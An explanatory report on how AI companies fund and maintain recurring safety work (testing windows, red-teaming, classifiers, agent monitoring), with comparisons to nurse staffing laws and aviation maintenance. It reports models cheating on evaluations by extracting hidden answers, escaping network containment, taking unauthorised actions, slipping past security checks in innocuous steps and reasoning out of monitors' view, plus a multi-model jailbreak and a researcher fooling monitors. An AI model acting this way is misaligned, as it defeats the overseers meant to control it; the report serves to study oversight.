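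Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Its outside testers included METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, but it declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). UK AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and found it about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

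Anthropic has not publicly explained the exclusion. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 despite similar limits. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets during a security test. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations. It may have been worried about containment, and there is no sign that it was trying to save money. The exclusion meant that UK AISI, which had found a serious problem in Mythos 5, could not check Mythos 5.1 before launch.

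Less is known about other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. It also found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 even though its own testing found a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on a standard test, above the 50 percent limit in its safety policy (*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*). The company argued that the score was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and meant for coding.

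A published system card is limited evidence on its own. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. It also found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Cards can also contain errors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, September 3, and 19 days later corrected the scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test.

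### What a short window leaves out

Evaluators who are short of time can still run existing tests, but they have more trouble designing new ones, repeating surprising results, and telling whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment.

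METR finished its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks, but left some checks incomplete. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then manually reviewed failed attempts and identified seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR could not complete an exact comparison of different scaffolds, and it relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that training had not taught the model to hide its abilities. It judged that none of this would change its conclusion that the risk was low.

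By June 2026 the measurement itself had become unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considered none of these figures robust, but believed from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A longer testing window would help only if METR used it to build harder tasks that are less open to cheating. METR had already warned in its *Progress Report* (2025), after evaluating GPT-5, that its approach would need "considerable work" as models improved.

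Anthropic has dropped some tests for a similar reason. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research ability, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. Retiring a test that every new model passes loses little information if something harder replaces it. Anthropic now uses CoBench, which asks a model to diagnose real faults that its engineers have solved, but says its most important evidence is staff experience of working with the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that Anthropic had been right to release Opus 4.6 but that its evaluation process was "breaking down".

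One alternative is to separate testing from launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week assessment, along with confidential information about how they used these models. METR considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising for judging misalignment than tests of one model at release (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). These assessments also don't delay launches, so a company has less reason to rush them. But a company could release a model between two assessments, before METR had examined it.

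### A shortage of time, computing and staff

The firms in the injury studies cut safety spending when they had little cash or were close to missing a target. Revenue at the leading AI companies is growing, and City AM valued OpenAI at $300 billion in its report on the shortened tests. Such a company can easily afford $27,000 of computing or another contractor, but spending more doesn't give it more time before a rival's launch, and experienced evaluators take time to hire. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people who know how to set up secure access for outsiders, and that those people may be too busy.

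Higher revenue can add to the pressure to shorten testing, because each day of delay then costs more. The cost also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two companies each postpone a launch by two weeks for further tests. Both earn the money a little later, and neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, some of its customers may leave for good. Each company might therefore accept a longer testing period that applied to everyone but refuse to adopt one alone.

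AI companies sometimes delay a release over safety concerns, so competition evidently doesn't override every warning. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). In late 2025 Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, an enhanced version of Gemini 3 Pro, for more safety testing while it sold Gemini 3 Pro itself (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Both delays concerned especially capable models, though, and a company that delays a release over an obvious danger may still give testers too little time to find dangers that are harder to detect.

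### Promises that companies can revise

A public promise to spend on safety, or to stop if a model proves too dangerous, also needs upkeep, because the company has to keep honouring it as the cost rises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's job was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

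Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, growth would have diluted it, because the promise covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023. If its computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the total. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team never came close to receiving its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said he had disagreed with the company's leadership over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI did not regularly publish how much computing power the team received, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it spoke to the press.

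Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it openly dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. On this view, if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead.

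Critics responded in November with a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that they accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since the benefit of pausing alone depends on what others do. But it would apply as long as any serious rival exists, so it could justify dropping almost any costly promise. A promise to pause is also an unusual kind of upkeep, because it costs nothing until a test shows danger and then costs more than all the tests together. Anthropic still commits to regularly evaluating its models for catastrophic risks and publishing the findings. Without the promise to pause, managers have to decide how to respond to a bad result while they are under the most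 pressure to release.

Outside evaluators also depend on a less formal commitment, the willingness of employees to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

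It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right, but they show how outside evaluation could weaken even if evaluators get as many days as before. METR's reports draw on questionnaires, interviews and incidents that companies choose to share. If employees become unsure what they may tell an evaluator, the evaluator will probably learn less and may not know what is missing.

Companies also influence what evaluators can publish. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and considers such reviews a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

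### Can automated red-teaming make up for shorter windows?

OpenAI cited automation in its reply to the Financial Times, and that automation has advanced a great deal since. The company now uses an AI attacker called GPT-Red to search for ways around its models' safeguards, then trains the models to resist the attacks it finds. One set of tests measures resistance to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI system that reads it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent.

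That is a larger gain than it may look. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from 98 percent at the old rate to 19 percent at the new one. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance at the new rate would be 88 percent, so a determined attacker who can automate attempts would still usually succeed.

A model trained against one attacker might learn to resist only that attacker's methods. OpenAI therefore had a separate attacker, not used in training, write half the prompts in its fixed tests of harmful requests. Astra refused most of these prompts too. Automation also makes it easier to look for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 100, testers need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, which software can do in a short time but people usually can't.

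People seem to be better than automated attackers at changing their approach. Trajectory Labs' red-teamers never got a working exploit (a way of using a software flaw to break in) from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, such as a software fix or an explanation of a type of flaw. In four of those sessions, they then got a working exploit with help from a second, weaker model. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploits in 24 scenarios, and useful information from only two of 200 questions.

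The two exercises used different tasks, so they don't show that people are generally better attackers. Anthropic also expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the finding less serious. But a test in which one attacker tries to get a forbidden answer from one model can't reveal an attack spread over several conversations and two models. Once people have found such a method, developers can teach it to an automated attacker and repeat it cheaply on every later model.

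Human and automated testing overlap. Trajectory Labs' team sent more than 6,500 requests in 74 hours, about 88 an hour, so software probably sent many of them. People also have to maintain automated tests. For its latest round, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked from its automated hacking test, added seven, and upgraded the model that checks for cheating.

Human testers can also examine the safeguards around a model. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they do a model's reasoning. Few outsiders could learn this from a week of online access to a model.

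Ordinary use reveals problems that neither kind of tester has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company let some employees use a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built tests for those failures. Anthropic acknowledged a related weakness in its evidence on Mythos 5.1, because its staff had used the model less before release than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the last risk assessment.

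Automation therefore makes up for a shorter testing window best where testers already know what to look for. To measure how many unfamiliar faults the shorter window misses, companies could let the same outside testers continue for a month after launch and publish how many serious faults they found each week. If testers found nearly all of them in the first few days, OpenAI's defence would be strong. If they kept finding serious faults in the third and fourth weeks, the release would have exposed users to faults that a longer window could have caught.

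## Do AI companies keep their classifiers and monitors up to date?

AI companies test models before release, but people keep trying to misuse them for as long as they are available. The companies therefore also run several safeguards alongside their models. Classifiers check requests and answers and can block them. Investigators look for users who are causing harm, and bug bounties reward outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Monitors watch the companies' own AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code.

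In this table the percentages come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Safeguard | Computing power | Delay | Effect on harmless work | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | About 1% to 24% on top of the model's own | Small, since they can check while the model writes | Some refusals or weaker answers | People to write rules, collect examples and retrain |
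| Misuse investigations | Moderate, to search past activity | Hours or more, after the event | Some mistaken action against accounts | Investigators |
| Bug bounties | Small | Until someone finds a fault | None | People to judge reports, plus the rewards |
| Monitors on the company's own agents | About 20% of the computing they monitor at OpenAI | Up to 30 minutes for an alert | Some harmless runs stopped for checks | People on call day and night |

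A classifier usually judges one conversation, whereas investigators can combine evidence from several accounts. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers together for these investigations, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They look for users who are trying to plan cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy OpenAI's models.

Bug bounties are starting to overlap with automated testing. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that would find at least as much as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It then removed the goal from its roadmap. Building the system was a one-time task, but Anthropic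 has to keep running it against new classifiers and fixing what it finds. The goal didn't commit the company to any particular frequency for this work.

### How Anthropic made a safeguard cheaper

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a set of rules it writes, called the "constitution". According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

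The researchers then built the classifiers on a smaller model. The full paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the protected model. It also refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. If a company spent $1 billion a year running its model (an invented figure), these classifiers would cost it another $237 million, which a manager looking for savings would notice.

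*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three redesigns of a safeguard at Anthropic. The first replaced separate classifiers for requests and answers, neither of which saw the whole exchange, with a single classifier that read both together. The new classifier let through fewer than half as many serious attacks per attempt, but cost 50 percent more to run.

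In the second redesign, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to a larger classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so the combination cost about 43% (33% + 10%) as much as running the large one on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

The third redesign replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. The probe reuses calculations the protected model already made while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. It passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the larger classifier, which reduced the compute used from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly eightfold.

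| Version | Computing, compared with the old system | Approximate addition to the model's own computing | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 24% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 36% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 7% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
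| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The third column assumes that the old system added 23.7 percent, like the one in the 2025 paper. Its figure for the final version agrees with Anthropic's "~1%". For the company that spends $1 billion a year on its model, the classifiers' cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million, so dropping them would save very little.

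The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but they measured the old system at 0.073 percent. The final version also refused more traffic than the two before it, so a little of the last saving came from refusing users more often.

The attack tests also don't prove that the final version is the strongest. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. If the final version were no stronger than the old system and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The rewards and questions also changed between rounds. But the results show no sign that Anthropic achieved its savings by accepting weaker protection.

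The redesign greatly reduced the cost of each request, but it needs a different kind of upkeep. The probe reads the internal activity of one particular model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Duan's tests showed that training a model further often makes an old probe less accurate. Anthropic therefore has to check the probe, and probably retrain it, for every new model.

### When users bear the cost

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It accepted that this would wrongly block far more requests because the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from ordinary biology. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

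Blocked questions went to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* called the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warned that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The software engineer Addy Osmani found that even a question about Fable 5's favourite lobe-finned fish went to Opus. Anthropic could earn money from Fable 5 immediately, while people with biology questions got weaker answers.

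Anthropic updated the classifier in August. Staff rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent.

A company can reduce false alarms by making a classifier more accurate or by making it more lenient. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and potentially dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many the classifier missed before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from greater accuracy.

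The later releases Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 still send some requests to weaker models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists three areas where this happens: offensive hacking, biology that could be used for good or harm, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. The company still advises professional biologists against using Fable for research or drug development. It has also set up a programme that gives verified life scientists access with fewer restrictions.

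After a switch, a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the original question is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so users can be blocked because of text they didn't write.

Some users also pay for blocked requests. If a biology classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request. It then charges separately for the weaker model's answer, with a credit for part of the cost of switching. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and only in the areas where its classifiers raise the fewest false alarms. But charging for mistaken blocks reduces the company's financial reason to prevent them, although complaints and lost customers still give it some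 reason to do so.

Users can only complain about a safeguard they can see. At launch, Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work were hidden. After a backlash, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that users would see every switch (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). Anthropic restricts a narrower set of requests on the less capable Opus 5 and 5.5, and says it is still adjusting the classifiers so that they block legitimate work less often.

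### The cost of watching a company's own agents

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its internal monitoring on the training runs and staff uses it considered most dangerous. In July, during a cybersecurity test, one of its research models got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools.

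OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers, though the figure varies widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. The monitoring also uses computing that OpenAI's researchers could otherwise use to train models.

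The system already has the structure that made Anthropic's classifiers cheap to run. Activation probes check every fragment of text the model produces, and more expensive AI reviewers examine whatever the probes flag. The system probably still costs more than those classifiers, because its reviewers have to follow an agent through a long series of actions, while a classifier may need to judge only one answer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by people who respond to what the layers find.

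The work for those people grows with the number of agents. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and software sends one in 10,000 to a person, who needs half an hour to investigate it. That makes 50 hours of work a day, enough for about seven people. If the agents' work triples, the company needs about 19 people. The computing used for monitoring grows almost automatically with the number of tasks, but someone has to decide to hire the extra staff, and without them the monitoring is diluted.

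### The September escape

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026).

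A month earlier, OpenAI had said that when an alert suggested a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, the run should have stopped about two hours sooner. The delay came after the monitor had worked and someone had responded within minutes, even though September 20 was a Sunday, so a lack of people on call doesn't explain it.

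OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. This was its second long interruption in two months, after a two-week pause in some training that it disclosed in August. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In November, OpenAI described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room operates in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

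Control Room is mostly a one-time measure, and it repairs the step that failed in September. Cutting off the network is similar, but engineers keep changing networks, and each change can open a new gap. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, which takes computing power for as long as the tests run. It also monitors everything its most advanced models do in research and in staff use.

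OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The versions employees use can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so a mistake in the first review could do damage before any customer sees the model. Each review needs qualified people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for good results, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration.

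If OpenAI's safety budget stopped growing, Control Room and the network barriers would still work for some time. The reviews, attack tests and human responses would come under strain first, because each new model and each expansion of research requires more of them.

### Can the monitors keep up with new models?

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that this will work less well as models improve, because they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

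A text-based monitor can decay even if the company retrains it on schedule, because the evidence it needs can disappear from the text. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. For now, the company needs to pay for both kinds of monitor, because replacing the text-based ones with the newer ones would be risky.

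OpenAI had to rebuild its monitoring because a more capable model had made the old monitor inadequate, even though the old monitor had not been cut or neglected. The model worked around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of the model for long tasks, then built monitors that judge a whole sequence of actions.

### Grok's image editing

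xAI's handling of its chatbot, Grok, is a clearer case of a company failing to block foreseeable harm. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in sexual poses or with little clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. On January 9, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, and days later it said it would block edits that showed real people in revealing clothing.

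If X could announce such a block within weeks, technical difficulty probably wasn't the main reason for launching without one. A popular image tool attracts users and subscribers, so xAI had a commercial motive to restrict it as little as possible. But the events don't show whether xAI had loosened an earlier safeguard, had too few people to maintain one, or had never built one, and only loosening one would count as a cut. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could abuse it, but it didn't make their requests any less harmful.

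### What the companies don't publish

Outsiders can't detect dilution at OpenAI or Anthropic because the companies' accounts leave out the information they would need. In its August account, OpenAI reports how much computing its monitoring uses and the deadlines for responding to alerts, but not the number of people who respond, the number of alerts they receive or the budget. Anthropic describes one round of retraining in detail in its account of the biology update but sets no schedule for the next. Cunningham and colleagues give precise figures for computing and refusals, but none for the staff who maintain the classifiers.

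Both companies have begun to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power, which Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators access to check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, will examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring from within the company. These groups could look for slow decay by running the same simulated incidents every few months and publishing how many the monitors caught and how long people took to respond.

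## What keeps recurring safety work funded?

Outside assessors can discover that a company has let its monitoring decline, but they can't make the company spend more. Governments have tried to keep such spending up by setting minimums, requiring companies to publish staffing figures, and imposing duties that regulators or auditors check. Money can also be kept in a fund that managers can't touch, and liability and insurance can make neglect expensive. Engineers can also design a service so that it needs less upkeep or stops running when its safeguards stop working.

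Some of the best evidence on minimums comes from hospitals, where nurses' time is a recurring safety measure. Several governments have limited by law how many patients each nurse may have.

### California's limit on patients per nurse

In 2004 California became the first US state to limit the number of patients per nurse, including a maximum of five on general medical and surgical wards. In *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no limit, using a 2006 survey of 22,336 nurses at 604 hospitals. Nurses on these wards averaged 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania.

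The researchers then examined the records of 1.1 million surgical patients at 444 of the larger hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days in California, 10 percent in New Jersey and 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They estimated that with California's average workload, New Jersey would have had 222 fewer deaths than its actual 1,598, and Pennsylvania 264 fewer than its 2,479.

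A comparison at one point in time can't establish cause, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or managers. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) therefore used the law as a test. Some Californian hospitals already met the limit, while others had to reduce their nurses' workloads. If lighter workloads protect patients, patient outcomes should have improved more at the hospitals that had to change.

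Cook and colleagues found no evidence that a law limiting the number of patients per nurse had made patients safer, as measured by bedsores and by deaths following complications such as pneumonia and sepsis. Nurses' workloads fell sharply between 2000–2002 and 2005–2006 at the 53 hospitals that had averaged more than six patients per nurse. But deaths following complications fell at every type of hospital, including those that already complied.

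Part of the reported improvement in staffing may not have been real. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found that the ratios in hospitals' financial reports improved substantially, but two national surveys showed no rise in the number of nurses in California or their hours in its hospitals. Hospitals could have moved nurses from jobs the limits didn't cover. Their reports also don't separate bedside care from administration or training. Nurses did notice some real change, however. 42 percent told Aiken and colleagues that they had fewer patients after the law, and only 10 percent had more.

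### A better test in Queensland

From July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse during the day and seven at night (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*). *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that weren't covered, before the rule began and two years later. It used 17,010 survey responses from nurses and the records of about 489,000 patients.

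The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11 percent at the hospitals under the rule and rose by 7 percent at the others, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions within a week stayed level under the rule and rose by 6 percent elsewhere. McHugh and colleagues estimate that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

The government had not chosen the 27 hospitals at random, and fewer than a third of the nurses contacted answered each survey. The fall in deaths also looks too large for staffing alone to explain. McHugh and colleagues estimate that one patient fewer per nurse lowers the odds of death by 7 percent, with a margin of error from 1 to 14 percent. At that rate, the gap of about 17 percent between the two groups of hospitals would require roughly 2.5 fewer patients per nurse. That is unlikely, because 21 of the 36 hospitals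 with reliable staffing data still had more than 4.5 patients per nurse afterwards, compared with 30 before. Either something else improved at the hospitals under the rule, or reducing the number of patients per nurse lowers deaths by more than the estimate suggests.

Staffing can also be adequate on average but dangerously low on some days. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covers 626,313 admissions at four hospital trusts. The risk of death rose by 8 percent for each of a patient's first five days on which the ward had fewer registered-nurse hours than its own average. A hospital could meet a monthly ratio and still have many such days, just as a review queue with enough staff on average can fail during a surge.

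### How minimums fail

A hospital can pay for nurses by cutting other staff. In California, 34 percent of nurses reported less use of unlicensed care workers after the law, and 27 percent reported less support from staff such as cleaners and clerks. Twenty-five percent also reported less use of licensed vocational nurses, who are less qualified, and only 15 percent reported more, although critics had expected hospitals to use these nurses to meet the limit.

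Weak enforcement can make a nurse staffing minimum optional. California's health department could demand an action plan from a hospital that violated the state's minimum, but couldn't fine it. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, yet only 63 percent of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

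A government can also withdraw a minimum before it takes effect. In April 2024 the US government adopted a rule requiring nursing homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, which is about 44 eight-hour shifts a day for a home with 100 residents. The rule was due to take effect in phases from 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. Congress barred enforcement until October 2034, and the government repealed the staffing requirements in December 2025. Homes must still assess what resources their residents need (Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*). The US health department presented the repeal as a way to expand access to care in rural and tribal areas (HHS, 2025).

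Required staffing ratios can also give companies less reason to improve their technology. If a regulator had held Waymo to its February 2026 ratio of one remote agent for every 43 cars, and better software then halved the number of requests, Waymo would still have to pay the same number of agents. A requirement based on results, such as California's 30-second limit for answering emergency services, avoids this problem.

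### Maintenance intervals in aviation

Aviation regulators let the minimum amount of servicing change as technology improves. US airlines must service parts at intervals measured in flight hours, flights or months. An airline can apply to lengthen an interval if its records show that the part is lasting well, so it can stop paying for servicing that better parts don't need.

Cost pressure can work through the same procedure. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard, after worn threads failed in the mechanism that adjusts the tail's horizontal stabilizer. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the wear on insufficient lubrication. In the mid-1980s, Alaska had lubricated the mechanism every 700 flight hours. By 1996 it had extended the interval in steps to eight months, or about 2,550 hours, with the Federal Aviation Administration's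 approval. The investigators counted the extension as a contributing cause because it made it more likely that a single missed or careless lubrication would allow dangerous wear.

The crash shows that an adjustable minimum needs its own upkeep, though one crash doesn't show that adjustable intervals generally fail. Someone at the regulator has to check the evidence for every extension, and consider how much the interval has grown in total as well as whether the latest step looks reasonable.

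### Do published numbers stop cuts?

Publishing staffing figures makes cuts harder to hide, but the company still decides whether to make them. Large platforms publish their moderator counts under the EU's Digital Services Act, yet TikTok and Meta have both cut moderation jobs since publishing their first counts in 2023. The cuts might have been deeper without publication, but finding out would require comparing these platforms with similar ones that published nothing.

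States have tried disclosure with hospitals too. After California set its limits, twelve other states passed laws requiring hospitals to have staffing committees or to disclose their staffing, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. New Jersey passed a reporting law in 2005. In Aiken and colleagues' survey the following year, its nurses had the heaviest workloads on medical and surgical wards, but the law was too new for this to be a fair test of disclosure.

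Driverless-car companies still don't publish how often their remote staff intervene. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements".

Such a law would expose dilution as well as cuts only if companies had to report workload alongside headcount, for example as requests per agent on duty. Wait times during the busiest hours would be more useful still, because they show whether the staff could cope. Publishing them would also reveal less about a company's technology than publishing its requests per mile.

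### Duties that a document can satisfy

Laws can go further by requiring the safety work itself. Some legal duties require work every day, but a company can meet others by writing and filing a document.

| Rule | What a document can largely satisfy | What needs continuing work |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | A written assessment of the risk of illegal content | Keeping the assessment current; removing illegal content quickly; handling complaints |
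| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A plan for monitoring the system after sale | Collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its life; reporting serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | A published safety framework; a report for each new model | Following the framework; reviewing it yearly; reporting critical incidents |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A contract with an auditor; a roadmap for technical controls | Monitoring models; checking that the controls work; fixing faults |

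Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to protecting the budget for moderation. Its regulator, Ofcom, recommends that large or high-risk platforms set performance targets for moderation and provide enough resources to meet them, allowing for sudden surges and the languages their British users speak. Platforms can use another method if they can show that it meets the law's requirements. Ofcom therefore has to judge what counts as enough, which requires skilled staff of its own.

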